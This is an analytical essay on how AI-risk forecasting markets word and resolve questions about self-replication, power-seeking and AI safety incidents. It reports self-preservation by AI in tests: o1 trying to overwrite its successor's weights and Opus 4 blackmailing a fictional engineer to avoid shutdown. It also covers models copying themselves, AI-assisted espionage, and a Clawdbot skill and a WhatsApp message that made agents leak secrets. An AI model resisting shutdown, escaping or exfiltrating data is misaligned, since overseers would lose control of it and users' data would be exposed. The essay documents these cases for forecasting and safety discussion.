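In the example, 50 − 41 is 9, which fails, and 51 − 41 is 10, which passes. Under this reading, the other 10 devices could all belong to a single other company. An AI that spread through 40 machines at one firm and 10 at its supplier would qualify, even though the clause is meant to uphold the words "open internet" in the title.

The fine print doesn't define a device. If an AI rented 50 virtual machines from Amazon and ran a copy on each, a reader could count 50 devices or only the physical computers hosting them. Amazon would own the devices either way, so the ownership clause would probably determine how the question resolved.

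A bigger gap is that the criteria don't require an AI to copy its weights, although the clause about dormant copies uses that as its example. The student's agent might be a few hundred lines of code that send every decision to a commercial model over the internet. Those lines are easy to copy, whereas the weights of a leading model are an enormous file that the student doesn't have. There is a good case that copies of the small program count, because the criteria refer to an "LLM or foundation model–based AI system" and the agent is based on an LLM. But the model itself hasn't replicated, and the company that runs it could stop all the copies by closing the student's account. People worried about an AI that nobody can switch off would regard that as a much smaller event.

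### What the Manifold copy inherits

Manifold's version opens with a promise to resolve the same way as the Metaculus question, then lists the criteria. A Metaculus administrator therefore decides the outcome, and the Manifold market follows that administrator's reading of "devices" and "credible sources" even if it is mistaken. A trader who reads only the criteria might think that the market's creator will apply them.

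They also depend on any clarification Metaculus adds later, whether or not the creator updates the pasted text. A copy from September 2025 still had the original wording. The promise doesn't cover what happens if Metaculus reverses a resolution after Manifold has paid out, or if Metaculus voids the question, although N/A would be the obvious equivalent in that case. In the pricing formula from earlier, the chance of a lenient ruling on a borderline case now depends on Metaculus, so a trader gains little by studying the Manifold creator's habits.

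The market stood at 82% on both 31 January 2025, with 17 traders, and 7 April, with 18. If a forecaster also saw a 90% chance that a model would have the ability by 2030, an 82% chance of an outbreak would mean that such a model had about a 91% chance of spreading to 50 devices in time (0.82 ÷ 0.90). That is very high for something a careful developer would try to prevent, but it is easier to believe once deliberate release counts, because one person with a capable model and bad intentions would be enough.

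Question 31320, the scam question described earlier, comes from the same series, but it requires the scam to be the AI's own idea. Manifold still had it at only 60% on 25 July 2025, although stealing $500 sounds easier than infecting 50 computers. An instruction to make $1,000 "WHATEVER IT TAKES" is allowed because it doesn't directly imply anything illegal. There must be evidence of intent, such as the model's written reasoning, so an AI that takes money because it is confused doesn't count. Both markets had few traders, so the difference in price is only weak evidence that requiring the AI to act on its own idea lowers the odds.

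The scam question also excludes safety tests, which the text of 31330 doesn't mention. Credible sources must report the scam before 2030, while 31330 apparently requires only that the replication occur before then.

### Power-seeking, and a developer who reacts

The questions so far are about what an AI does, but the Forecasting Research Institute produced one that also depends on how people respond.

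For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Among 265 longer-range AI questions already on forecasting sites, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, they found only two about power-seeking, a category that included deception.

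One expert had suggested "Power-seeking behavior: conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". The resulting question is whether, by 2050, AI developers will try to disable or destroy a system that they created, and that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has autonomously done at least one of the following:

- requisitioned a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
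- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- taken steps to propagate itself, or to get around attempts to curtail it
- engaged in hacking

The developers may act by choice or because a regulator forces them to, and they don't have to succeed.

Suppose two companies each discover that their model has been breaking into servers to mine cryptocurrency. One shuts its model down, while the other patches a few settings and keeps selling access. Only the shutdown would resolve the question YES, although the model still in use is arguably more dangerous. If every developer responded like the second company, the question could resolve NO even if power-seeking models were common.

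Including the response helps because a shutdown is easier to verify than a machine's motives. It also filters out trivial cases. "Tried to manipulate people" could cover a chatbot that begs a user not to close the window, and an AI may open a wallet because a customer asked it to. A company that disables a product worth at least $5 million presumably thinks something serious has happened.

That filter works only if the misbehaviour caused the shutdown. The title has "due to", but the criteria require only that the attempt come "after" the behaviour. Companies routinely retire old models, so if a model hacked something and its maker replaced it with a better one the following year, a literal reader could call that a YES, even though nobody had shut it down for hacking. The words "due to" in the title are the best argument against that reading.

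The cost threshold can also be awkward to apply, because most agents are cheap programs built on a model that someone else trained at great expense. A start-up might spend $50,000 on such an agent and then shut it down for hacking, but someone else would have created the model that cost millions.

The original text requires the developers to act by 2050. The description of Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting* calls the questions "only slightly edited", but this version requires credible sources to report the attempt by 2050. A shutdown that a laboratory kept secret would satisfy the original but not the Manifold version.

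In the study, eight superforecasters gave the event a 38% chance on average and five experts gave it 54%. Forecasts on the two sites were higher. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting* had a median of 70% from 12 forecasters on 8 October 2024, and the Manifold market was at 66%, with eight traders, on 17 May 2025. The study's main survey of superforecasters dates from July 2023, so the later figures may reflect more than a year of progress in AI as well as different forecasters and slightly different wording.

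McCaslin and colleagues also measured how much the answer would change forecasters' estimates of extinction risk. A YES would multiply the superforecasters' estimate by 2.4 on average and the experts' by 1.4, and a NO would cut the experts' estimate to about 0.6 of its previous level. The experts' drop after a NO makes sense if they expected developers to notice and react to dangerous behaviour. Someone who expected developers to ignore it would learn much less from a NO.

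lbiii (2024), in *Conditional Trees for AI Risk*, introduced the series on Metaculus that August. Manifold has a market that repeats the exercise with mana. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* gave a 45% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people if a power-seeking AI had been shut down, and 13% if not. Only two people had traded in it, and since nobody is likely to collect on human extinction, the numbers deserve little weight.

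### Deaths from a rogue AI

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1* concerns a million deaths, and its creator also excludes incidents "where operators were aware of the risks but ignored them". The AI's actions must be unexpected, and its operators must not have been reasonably able to predict them. Deaths that result from human decisions, with AI as a mere tool, don't count either. The creator's example is war.

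The clause presumably exists to separate a rogue machine from a negligent owner. But AI companies publish long accounts of what their systems might do wrong, and a published warning would be evidence that the operators knew of the danger. If a company warned that its model might sabotage a power grid, released it anyway, and a million people died when it did, the market could resolve "Never" after the kind of disaster most people would have in mind when they read the title.

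The Forecasting Research Institute's question about mass deaths depends on whether humans intended the deaths, not whether they foresaw them. In the version that McCaslin and colleagues used, AI must cause more than a million deaths, and a panel of experts must find that no human with at least nominal control over the AI's decisions intended them. The case of the company that ignored its own warning about the grid would count, because the company was reckless but didn't mean to kill anyone.

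That question also sets a condition about the response. Within two years, a panel must judge that the world's reaction has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. Seven superforecasters put the chance of both the deaths and a poor response at 6%. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people, will the* (2024) had a median of 69% from 22 forecasters, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the Metaculus question assumes the deaths have happened.

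On 7 February 2026, the eight traders in the Manifold market about a rogue AI put 22% on "Never" and a total of 36% on dates up to 2050. Those figures combine the risk of a catastrophe with guesses about what the AI's operators will have known. On 27 December 2024, Metaculus had a similar proposal in review, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause at least the...*, which listed thresholds from 100 deaths to a million. The title includes "rogue" and "acting autonomously", but it is unclear whether its author meant to exclude known risks, or whether moderators ever approved the question.

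### December 2024: o1, Fudan and a quick NO

Two reports in December 2024 gave people reason to think that AI self-replication had already happened. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had given OpenAI's new model o1 a goal and told it to pursue that goal strongly. The testers planted a memo in o1's files saying that another model was going to replace it. In a small share of runs, o1 tried to copy what the files presented as its own weights over those of its successor. The files were fake, so no real weights moved, but many people who read about the test online concluded that o1 had tried to escape.

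The other report came from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. They gave models from Meta and Alibaba software for running commands and told the models to replicate. In at least half of the trials the models produced a separate working copy, and the researchers announced that AI had crossed a "red line". Sceptics answered that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and that the models had ready-made scripts to run. They argued that a virus can be contained because it can't get around a serious effort to patch the security hole it uses, and can't gain new abilities once it has spread. On that argument, the experiment had mainly shown that the models could copy themselves, which is easier than the "survive in the wild" part of Amodei's phrase.

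Question 30878 was the version of 16014 that covered only the last weeks of 2024. It opened on 9 December, a few days after the o1 report, and Metaculus closed it to forecasts the next day. Its 5% forecast came from 29 forecasters, some of whom may have been bots, and half of them gave probabilities between 3% and 15%. The question resolved NO.

The 5% may look odd next to the 95% that 16014 had reached that autumn, but 16014 ran to the end of 2032, which is about 128 times as long. If an AI break-in were equally likely in every 23-day period, a 95% chance over the whole stretch would imply

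1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 2.3%

for any one of them. So 5% was, if anything, slightly high for three weeks. Forecasters may have been allowing for a lenient ruling on a recent report, or simply avoiding very low numbers.

It is not established whether anyone brought up o1 or the Fudan paper under 30878. Whoever resolved it NO didn't count either of them, but may not have considered them. No dispute appears under the self-replication questions. Nobody had commented on 28134 by November 2025, and in April 2025 the only comment visible on Manifold's copy of 31330 pointed readers to the other questions in the series, without asking for a ruling.

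The wordings would have handled the reports very differently, as a comparison shows.

| Question | The o1 test | The Fudan experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access (30878) | Weak case: everything happened inside an environment that the testers had built | Weak case: the researchers told the models to copy themselves in a test |
| First model able to self-replicate (28134) | Weak case: an attempt, with no real weights to copy | Strongest case of all, if "autonomous" allows instructions and ready-made tools |
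| "Replicate and survive in the wild" | OpenAI would have to make the claim | Fudan is not on the list of organizations whose claim counts |
| Fifty devices (31330) | Far short | Far short |
| Power-seeking and shutdown | Arguably one of the listed behaviours, but an attempt to disable o1 must follow | Doubtful: the models acted on orders, and the researchers hadn't developed them |

The power-seeking question comes closest to covering the o1 test, because its text doesn't exclude experiments. Trying to overwrite a successor could qualify as a step toward propagating itself or getting around the developers' control. If someone accepted that and also read "after" literally, the only remaining condition would be for OpenAI to retire o1.

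The Fudan paper matters most for question 28134. If an administrator accepted it as proof of the ability, the answer would be a date in 2024. In February 2025 the question's two forecasters still put three quarters of their probability on dates after 7 December 2025, so they evidently thought acceptance was unlikely, unless they had forecast before the paper came out and never updated.

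## The 2025 questions: an author's judgment against strict criteria

Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, publishes ten predictions about AI in his Forbes column at the end of each year. According to Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2025*, that year's list included AI data centres in space and "the first real AI safety incident". Toews cited Apollo's December 2024 experiments as a sign that such an incident was not far-fetched. HenriThunberg, a Manifold user, made a market on the prediction and left the verdict to Toews. ProjectVictory, a trader who doubted Toews' verdicts, opened a rival market with strict criteria.

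### A market that left the verdict to Toews

Thunberg's Manifold market, *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, uses the Forbes text as its description. Toews used "AI safety" to mean the risk that AI systems act against human interests and outside human control, excluding other harms such as surveillance and bias. He wrote that nobody had yet publicly reported a real incident of this kind and that the first one would probably hurt no one. He suggested that a model might, for example, secretly copy itself to another server to preserve itself, or hide its abilities during an evaluation to avoid stricter scrutiny.

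It's unclear from these examples what makes an incident "real". Toews thought Apollo had shown that models could deceive people when prompted in certain ways, yet he still called the danger "entirely theoretical", so an experiment staged to provoke deception was not enough. But his second example, a model hiding its abilities from an evaluation, can only happen during a test. Perhaps he would have counted an incident in a genuine evaluation, whose result affects how a company releases its model, and excluded one in an invented scenario, but he didn't say.

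Thunberg did not try to fill the gap. He promised to resolve the market to whatever Toews wrote in his review of the year, "even if I or others disagree with his decision". He added that he might bet, since he had no power over the outcome. This arrangement prevents a creator from betting on a market and then ruling in their own favour, but Toews had no duty to answer traders' questions about edge cases, and he would be judging his own prediction.

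An earlier market with the same rule, Manifold's *The Microsoft/OpenAI relationship will begin to fray*, resolved YES on 17 December 2024. When a trader asked why, someone who had bought Ṁ6,616 of YES replied that the reasons were in the Forbes article. It had come out on 8 December, so anyone who read it while trading was open could bet on a known result. Another trader thought the market left "too much room for speculation upon resolution". Thunberg kept the rule for the 2026 predictions. Under Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, a user asked for the resolution criteria and was told "his personal judgment".

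The Manifold market on the safety incident stood at 48% on 28 April 2025, with 14 traders, and at 40% on 30 October, with 18. At the end of December, Toews (2025) marked the prediction "Wrong" in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. Under Thunberg's rule, the market should then have resolved NO, but the resolution he recorded is unknown.

### ProjectVictory's rival market

ProjectVictory commented under Thunberg's market that they would gladly bet it down to 20% if it had stricter criteria and did not rely on the author's assessment. They added, "Last time I found a lot of their resolutions questionable," but did not name any.

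*How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?* (Toews, 2024) marks six of the ten predictions for that year "Right". One was that an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models, would see "meaningful adoption". Toews' evidence included hundreds of thousands of downloads of a rival design called Mamba, but someone with a different idea of "meaningful" could have marked the prediction wrong. For 2025, he marked five predictions right and five wrong. He took credit for predicting "major progress" on AI that builds better AI, while conceding that "No one has gotten this to work yet". He marked wrong his prediction that robotaxis would win at least a tenth of the ride-hailing market in five American cities, because they had done so in three.

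The pricing formula gives a rough idea of how lenient traders expected Toews to be when the price was 48%. If ProjectVictory was right that a clear incident had a 20% chance, the other 28 points had to come from borderline incidents that Toews would accept. Even if a borderline incident was certain to occur whenever a clear one didn't, traders had to expect a 35% chance that he would accept it (0.28 ÷ 0.80). But they may have thought a clear incident was more likely than ProjectVictory did.

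A reply to the comment used a Tesla crash to show how broadly the term could be read. If a Tesla drives itself into a truck and kills someone, a person could call the crash an AI safety incident because an autonomous system malfunctioned, but crashes like that had already happened.

Manifold's rival question, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, lists types of incident that each resolve separately, which avoids disputes over the term. It had 20 traders on 18 April 2025 and 27 on 24 May.

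| Option | 18 April | 24 May |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly self-driving accident, driver present | 83% | 77% |
| Any incident involving prompt injection in a live system | 76% | 70% |
| Another deadly crime planned with an LLM | 66% | 66% |
| Cybersecurity incident caused by AI-written code | 68% | 64% |
| Internal investigation over police use of AI | 67% | 63% |
| Deadly incident involving autonomous military equipment | 62% | 56% |
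| Deadly self-driving accident, no driver present | 60% | 54% |
| Serious incident directly attributed to a misaligned agent | 38% | 47% |
| Cybersecurity incident directly attributed to a misaligned agent | 40% | 46% |
| Serious incident involving persuasion or blackmail by AI | 37% | 38% |
| Deadly incident involving autonomous manufacturing equipment | 41% | 36% |
| Cybersecurity incident caused by running an AI in a live system | 45% | 35% |
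| Deadly incident caused by an AI medical system | 43% | 33% |

Prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that an AI will read. A fourteenth option was a duplicate and resolved N/A. None of the others had resolved by 24 May, and ProjectVictory's year-end rulings on them are unknown.

A "serious" incident had to involve a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, excluding damage to test equipment. A "cybersecurity" incident had to expose sensitive data, allow access to a protected system or delete important data, and it didn't count if the vulnerability was fixed before it caused damage. ProjectVictory promised to judge the two options about misaligned agents strictly, requiring unambiguous evidence that the AI "acted maliciously and intentionally" in pursuit of goals beyond what the "user or developers" intended. The blackmail option was looser, because a case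 could count even if a criminal was guiding the AI, as long as the AI was heavily involved in the extortion.

These rules tighten Toews' definition, but they also change which events count. If a model secretly copied itself to another of its developer's servers and engineers deleted the copy an hour later, that would be almost exactly Toews' first example. ProjectVictory's market might well have no option for it, because nobody was hurt and nothing was lost. A fatal crash caused by a faulty autopilot would settle an option in that market but have no bearing on Toews' prediction. So someone who thought Thunberg's market was overpriced couldn't use ProjectVictory's to make the same bet under better rules.

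The probabilities weren't especially low either, despite the strict criteria. In May the two misaligned-agent options were at 47% and 46%, close to where Thunberg's market had been in late April and more than double ProjectVictory's 20%.

### "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything"

The user WilliamGunn objected to the words "directly and unambiguously". He argued that nothing would ever resolve YES under them, and that this would "say more about the resolver than the question". ProjectVictory answered that the criteria for misaligned agents were strict on purpose, so that YES would mostly mean something new had happened, and that rumours and speculation shouldn't settle a market.

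WilliamGunn replied that evidence about AI incidents is never direct and unambiguous, so someone will have to make a judgment, and the question's wording should make that clear. He suggested starting the question with "Will I believe that...". Traders needed to know whether ProjectVictory would accept evidence good enough for most people, or wanted a sworn statement from an investigator that the AI was responsible and the incident would not have happened without it.

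ProjectVictory didn't require proof that an incident could not have happened without AI, saying this would take "unreasonable amounts of speculation". Official confirmation that AI was directly involved would be enough. Investigators might establish, for example, that an AI had written the faulty code, or that a car on autopilot had crashed on its own rather than been hit by another driver.

This made most of the options easier to satisfy than WilliamGunn had feared, but his objection still applied to the two about misaligned agents. An investigator can check who wrote a piece of code, but it is much less clear who could confirm that an AI acted maliciously, or what evidence would show it. The scam question described earlier at least mentions a model's written reasoning and an unambiguous pattern of behaviour, while ProjectVictory's description gives no such guidance.

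WilliamGunn also proposed relying on public catalogues of AI incidents, such as those of AIAAIC and the OECD. AIAAIC had already listed the case of a man who used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Cybertruck at a Trump hotel. ProjectVictory agreed that this could count as an AI safety incident, promised to watch the catalogues, and added the option about "another" deadly crime. The word "another" excluded the Cybertruck case, which would have resolved the option YES immediately and made it pointless. When another trader suggested that scattered reports from the war in Ukraine might already settle the military option, ProjectVictory asked for a link to a specific case from 2025 and repeated that a weapon killing its intended target did not qualify.

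### Written rules or a trusted judge

Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher who has made many Manifold markets, complained in 2024 about how little detail most question writers give. He also found most of them "too inactive or lazy" to deal with concerns that traders raised in the comments. He said that two of the three questions he had invested most in depended heavily on details that their text didn't specify. He guessed, without counting, that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold had an ambiguity big enough to move his forecast by more than 10%.

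One of Pfau's examples is a definition of AI that can survive on its own, which requires the AI to avoid deactivation "in the wild". This might only require renting space from several cloud companies and restarting any deleted copies, or it might require infiltrating secured private computing clusters, which Pfau thought would take a team of human engineers. He also examined the questions about autonomous replication in a Forecasting Research Institute study, and thought their ambiguity could account for up to a tenfold difference between people's probabilities.

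Pfau wanted Manifold to display well-defined questions prominently. Users could vote on which ones qualified, or creators could earn a badge for answering every request for clarification. The badge would depend as much on creators' behaviour as on their wording. A creator who answers within a day can clarify a vague question, as ProjectVictory partly did, but traders in Thunberg's market had to wait until December to learn what Toews had meant.

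The case for a trusted judge is that nobody can describe in advance an event unlike anything that has happened before. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, leaves many of its questions to a resolution council. But its notes on a question about how much extinction risk a larger model would bring include the admission that a council "feels like it defeats the point a bit", because its members might know no more than the forecasters. Judges can help with evidence that no question text could have anticipated, but only if that evidence exists.

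Some creators combine their own judgment with strict criteria. In Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown*, the creator promised to use "my best judgement" and explained what would guide it. Certainty of about 90% was enough. The AI's steps had to have a plausible chance of working against intelligent humans, so a chatbot that begged its user not to turn it off would not count. The shutdown had to be real, not simulated, and attempts that people had deliberately elicited for research were excluded.

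A trader could use those notes to predict how the creator would treat Apollo's o1 test, which appeared a few weeks before the deadline. The test was a simulation that deliberately elicited the behaviour, so two of the considerations pointed to NO. The market resolved NO on 1 January 2025, though it is unclear whether the creator considered o1. Publishing such notes seems better than either Toews' unexplained judgment or the bare word "unambiguously", because traders can see how the judge thinks and the judge can still decide cases that the text doesn't settle.

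### A boundary, and a list of conditions

Two other questions from 2025 were attempts to define a break-in more carefully than Metaculus 16014 had. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), question 34397, opened on 9 May 2025 and allows dates up to the end of 2049. Its full title continues "outside its designated environment" and doesn't include the words "independently" and "reported", which cause trouble in 16014.

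An AI in a sandbox has an obvious designated environment, and it crosses the boundary if it gets out and enters another machine without permission. "Designated environment" is harder to apply to the bookshop's agent, whose job was to browse competitors' websites, but both possible readings favour YES. If its environment is every page it was meant to visit, the password-protected prices are outside it. If its environment is the computer it runs on, the whole internet is outside it, and we only have to decide whether the agent had permission.

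People would disagree more about a thief's agent. The thief arguably designated the online shops by pointing the agent at them, although neither the shops nor the company that made the model agreed to it. The title doesn't specify whose designation matters, so the resolution criteria have to.

The Manifold market based on a passage from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues dangers from AI, goes much further. It resolves YES if a single case meets all four of these conditions by 31 December 2045:

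1. **Documentation.** A national government, regulator, law-enforcement or security agency, or international organization describes the incident in an official report, or a major news organization clearly reports such a body's findings.
2. **Autonomous behaviour.** A deployed AI, acting on its own initiative, gets into a system or service that people have restricted because misuse could cause serious harm. Alternatively, it gives somebody else new access to such a system or its data, against its operators' intentions. The examples are control systems for critical infrastructure, private stores of serious hacking tools, and restricted files or services for making biological, chemical or nuclear materials.
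3. **No direct human intent.** The people deploying or using the AI did not explicitly tell it to break in or obtain the restricted data. "Improve our security" is acceptable, but "steal these secrets" is not.
4. **Severity.** A government body or international organization, or a news report citing one, calls the event a serious or major security breach, or uses equivalent words.

Access alone counts, even if nobody builds a weapon with what the AI finds. A security exercise against a mock target doesn't count unless officials later decide it broke through real restrictions. A deliberate attack also doesn't count if a person uses the AI as a "dumb tool", for instance by scripting exactly what it should do.

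The bookshop's agent can't meet the second condition, because nobody restricts a price list to prevent serious harm. A better candidate would be an agent that a factory has told to cut its electricity bill, and that does so by breaking into the power grid's control system. That would meet the conditions on autonomy and intent. But if the grid operator fixes the vulnerability and tells no one, the intrusion fails the documentation and severity conditions, however dangerous it was. It could also fail them if the regulator publishes a report but describes the intrusion only as "an unauthorized access event".

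The creator or moderators still decide borderline cases in good faith on the balance of evidence, and lean against counting incidents that are very ambiguous or thinly documented. The market stood at 61% on 16 December 2025, with only three traders and twenty years left to run.

### The Opus 4 blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report that quickly made headlines. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) described a test that placed the model in a fictional scenario where engineers planned to shut it down. The model often resorted to blackmail to stop them.

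None of these markets has a known ruling on the test. Toews didn't mention it in his review, and his prediction concerned an incident "in the real world". ProjectVictory's blackmail option depended on the definition of a serious incident, because a threat against a fictional engineer causes no injury and no $100,000 loss. The MIT-based market excludes simulated systems. The scam question excludes safety tests, but a scam that arises by accident inside an AI company can count if it affects a real person. vluzko's market, which lists a blackmailing chatbot among its examples, was still open in July.

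The blackmail option in ProjectVictory's market rose by only one point between 18 April and 24 May, the day after Nolan's article. The misaligned-agent options rose by nine and six points, while every other option fell or stayed level. Traders may have seen the test as a sign that real misbehaviour was more likely, but not as an example of it. However, there were few traders and the copies are five weeks apart, so the changes could have other causes.

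The release did start an argument about a different clause. Anthropic ranks models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and defined ASL-3 models as those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous capabilities. In Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, the creator noted that Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 and proposed to resolve YES the next morning unless anyone objected, which a trader did. In another Manifold market, a trader quoted Anthropic's statement that the protections were precautionary and that it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold. The traders disagreed over whether to settle questions about a model's level by what the model can do or by what precautions its maker takes. The final rulings in both markets are unknown.

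### The espionage campaign and who set the goal

GTG-1002, a hacking group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, raised a different difficulty because its targets were real. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, reports that the company first noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, summarized Anthropic's claim that the hackers had used Claude to automate a significant part of an effort to steal information from around 30 organizations. Experts had questions about the company's account.

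Toews accepted that Claude had hacked autonomously but ruled that this wasn't an AI safety incident. The hackers had defined its goals and directed its high-level actions, so Claude was doing what its users wanted. A system that had gone rogue would form its own goals and act on them against its users' intentions.

ProjectVictory had worried about generous marking, but Toews declined to count a famous AI attack that he could have claimed as a success. A trader holding YES could still have complained that he had narrowed the test. The original prediction was about AI acting against "human interests" and outside human control, and an espionage campaign harms many humans. Only the review made the users' intentions decisive, and traders could not appeal under Thunberg's rule.

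In ProjectVictory's market, a misaligned agent had to pursue goals beyond what the "user or developers" intended. The users intended the spying, though Anthropic did not. The natural reading of "or" is that the goal must be one that neither of them intended, which rules the campaign out. The option about running an AI in a live system fit better, since the description allows incidents that result from misuse, provided that the attack exposed data or opened up a protected system.

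The AI Incident Database, a catalogue similar to those WilliamGunn recommended, lists the campaign as an incident and includes The New York Times' *A.I. Agents Usher in a New Era of Cyberespionage* (2025) among the reports on it. A market that relied only on this catalogue could therefore have counted the campaign, which Toews rejected.

Another creator had already taken a different view of AIs acting on human orders. In February 2025, OlegEterevsky wrote on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* that he would count a disaster if a human simply told an AI to cause it and left the details to the AI, but not if the AI was only a research assistant. He would rule NO if terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb that they could have built from a manual, but YES if ChatGPT invented a new type that made a much bigger explosion possible.

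The espionage campaign might pass that test, depending on how much the hackers planned, but the market also requires $1 billion of damage, with each death counting as $10 million. Eterevsky intended to resolve a year as N/A if it had only borderline incidents. One trader asked for a percentage resolution instead, because N/A would take back profits from people who had already sold. Eterevsky was willing to consider 50%, but thought finer percentages would be too subjective.

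The MIT-based market would exclude the campaign under its third condition if the hackers explicitly told Claude to break in. The exclusion for "dumb tools" might not have ruled it out, since the hackers left much of the work to Claude. Anthropic's announcement was also a company statement, not a report from an official body.

The title of Metaculus 34397 doesn't by itself make clear whether hacking on a user's orders counts. Forecasters don't seem to have thought that such hacking counted. Their median date was about three years away both before and after Anthropic's announcement on 13 November 2025. On 4 July, the median of 14 forecasters was 10 July 2028. On 24 November, the question was still open, and the median of 16 forecasters was 20 November 2028.

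## Early 2026: the Clawdbot market and its two meanings of exfiltration

In November 2025, the Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger released Clawdbot, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. It suddenly became popular in late January 2026. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that the agent had collected more than 85,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week.

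The Manifold user PierreS opened a market on whether a clawdbot would be proven to have "exfiltrated without help from its human to another host" by the end of February. The question seems to be about a bot escaping, but the market's description, which an AI wrote, was about whether a bot had leaked data.

### The agent and the site where agents posted

A clawdbot sends its user's requests to a language model and carries out the actions the model returns. It can read files, run commands, browse the web and send email. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is designed to act without waiting for a prompt. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can upload to a public directory called ClawdHub (later ClawHub). Many users keep the keys to their paid online accounts in a file named .env, which the clawdbot can read.

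Steinberger changed Clawdbot's name to Moltbot on 27 January at the request of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and soon afterwards changed it again to OpenClaw. The market covers all three names.

Moltbook, a discussion site for these agents, appeared at about the same time. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an agent write all the code. In less than a week the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents and more than 100,000 messages, or roughly one message for every fifteen agents. As Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, described, agents were apparently inventing religions and writing manifestos against humanity. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom *Welcome to Moltbook* quotes, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" means a sudden, self-sustaining jump in what AI can do.)

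Some of the talk was explicitly about agents escaping. Mission Cloud, a cloud services company, wrote that agents on Moltbook had built Moltbunker, a system with no kill switch that let them copy themselves to remote machines without their owners' knowledge. *Personality Self Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, said Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam that would never come to anything, but took the underlying idea seriously.

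Moltbook posts were poor evidence of what the agents were doing. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some humans appeared to be posing as AI there. A security researcher posed as an AI for Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* (2026), apparently without anyone noticing, and the first three replies to a post on a popular board were all spam. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested asking whether a post had real causes and real effects outside the site. A bot's announcement that it had escaped would fail that test without an outside effect, such as a copy of the bot running on a stranger's server.

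### What the title asks and what the description asks

The full title of Manifold's *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated* includes a destination but not what the bot exfiltrates, so the natural reading is self-exfiltration, meaning that the bot moves itself. A clawdbot consists of a program, its settings and its saved memories, so it could escape without the weights of the model it uses, by starting a copy of those files on a rented server and keeping its owner from shutting the copy down.

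The description specifies that the bot must exfiltrate data. The market resolves YES if credible research or official documentation shows that a clawdbot "exfiltrated data to a remote host without direct human instruction or approval" at the time. The bot has to do this through its own actions, not its user's manual commands. A human may have set it up, and a successful demonstration by researchers is enough.

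An escape that nobody ordered would satisfy both the title and the description, because a bot that copies itself to another machine also sends data there. The description alone would also cover a bot that emailed its owner's passwords to a stranger without copying itself anywhere. An event that fits the description is therefore at least as likely as an unprompted escape, and in practice far more likely.

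The title is also looser than the description about human help. In the title, "its human" means the bot's owner, so help from a hacker would not seem to matter. The description rules out "direct human instruction", which could include a hacker's. A bot that moved to a new server because a hacker told it to might therefore count under the title but not the description.

The AI that wrote the description seems to have taken some of its material from security blogs. One passage closely follows a post in which Chang, Narajala and Habler, of the technology company Cisco, tested a skill named "What Would Elon Do?". They wrote that the skill contained an instruction for the bot to run a command that sends data, without the user's knowledge, to a server controlled by the skill's author. The description has almost the same sentence, but about "skills" in the plural. It also uses the post's wording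 about "the tool" facilitating active data exfiltration, but applies it to Clawdbot itself rather than to the skill. This turns a finding about one add-on into a statement about the whole program.

The description also mentions "internal testing" in which the contents of .env files had leaked. This matches a test by Straiker, a security company, whose staff got a clawdbot to hand over its .env file by sending it a WhatsApp message. Since the criteria accept demonstrations, a trader could argue for YES on the grounds that the description reported an event that already met them. A trader could also use the description to argue for NO, because PierreS would hardly have asked in the title about something that the description reported as fact.

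A smaller oddity is that the acceptable sources include security advisories from "Anthropic or the Clawdbot project", although Anthropic didn't make Clawdbot. The company makes a model that many clawdbots use, and it had complained about the name.

### Seven comments from AI accounts

Seven comments in the 23 February copy have a robot symbol, which apparently marks accounts run by AI. In one, CalibratedGhosts introduces itself as a system of three agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another is by Marvin, which claims to be "an actual clawdbot".

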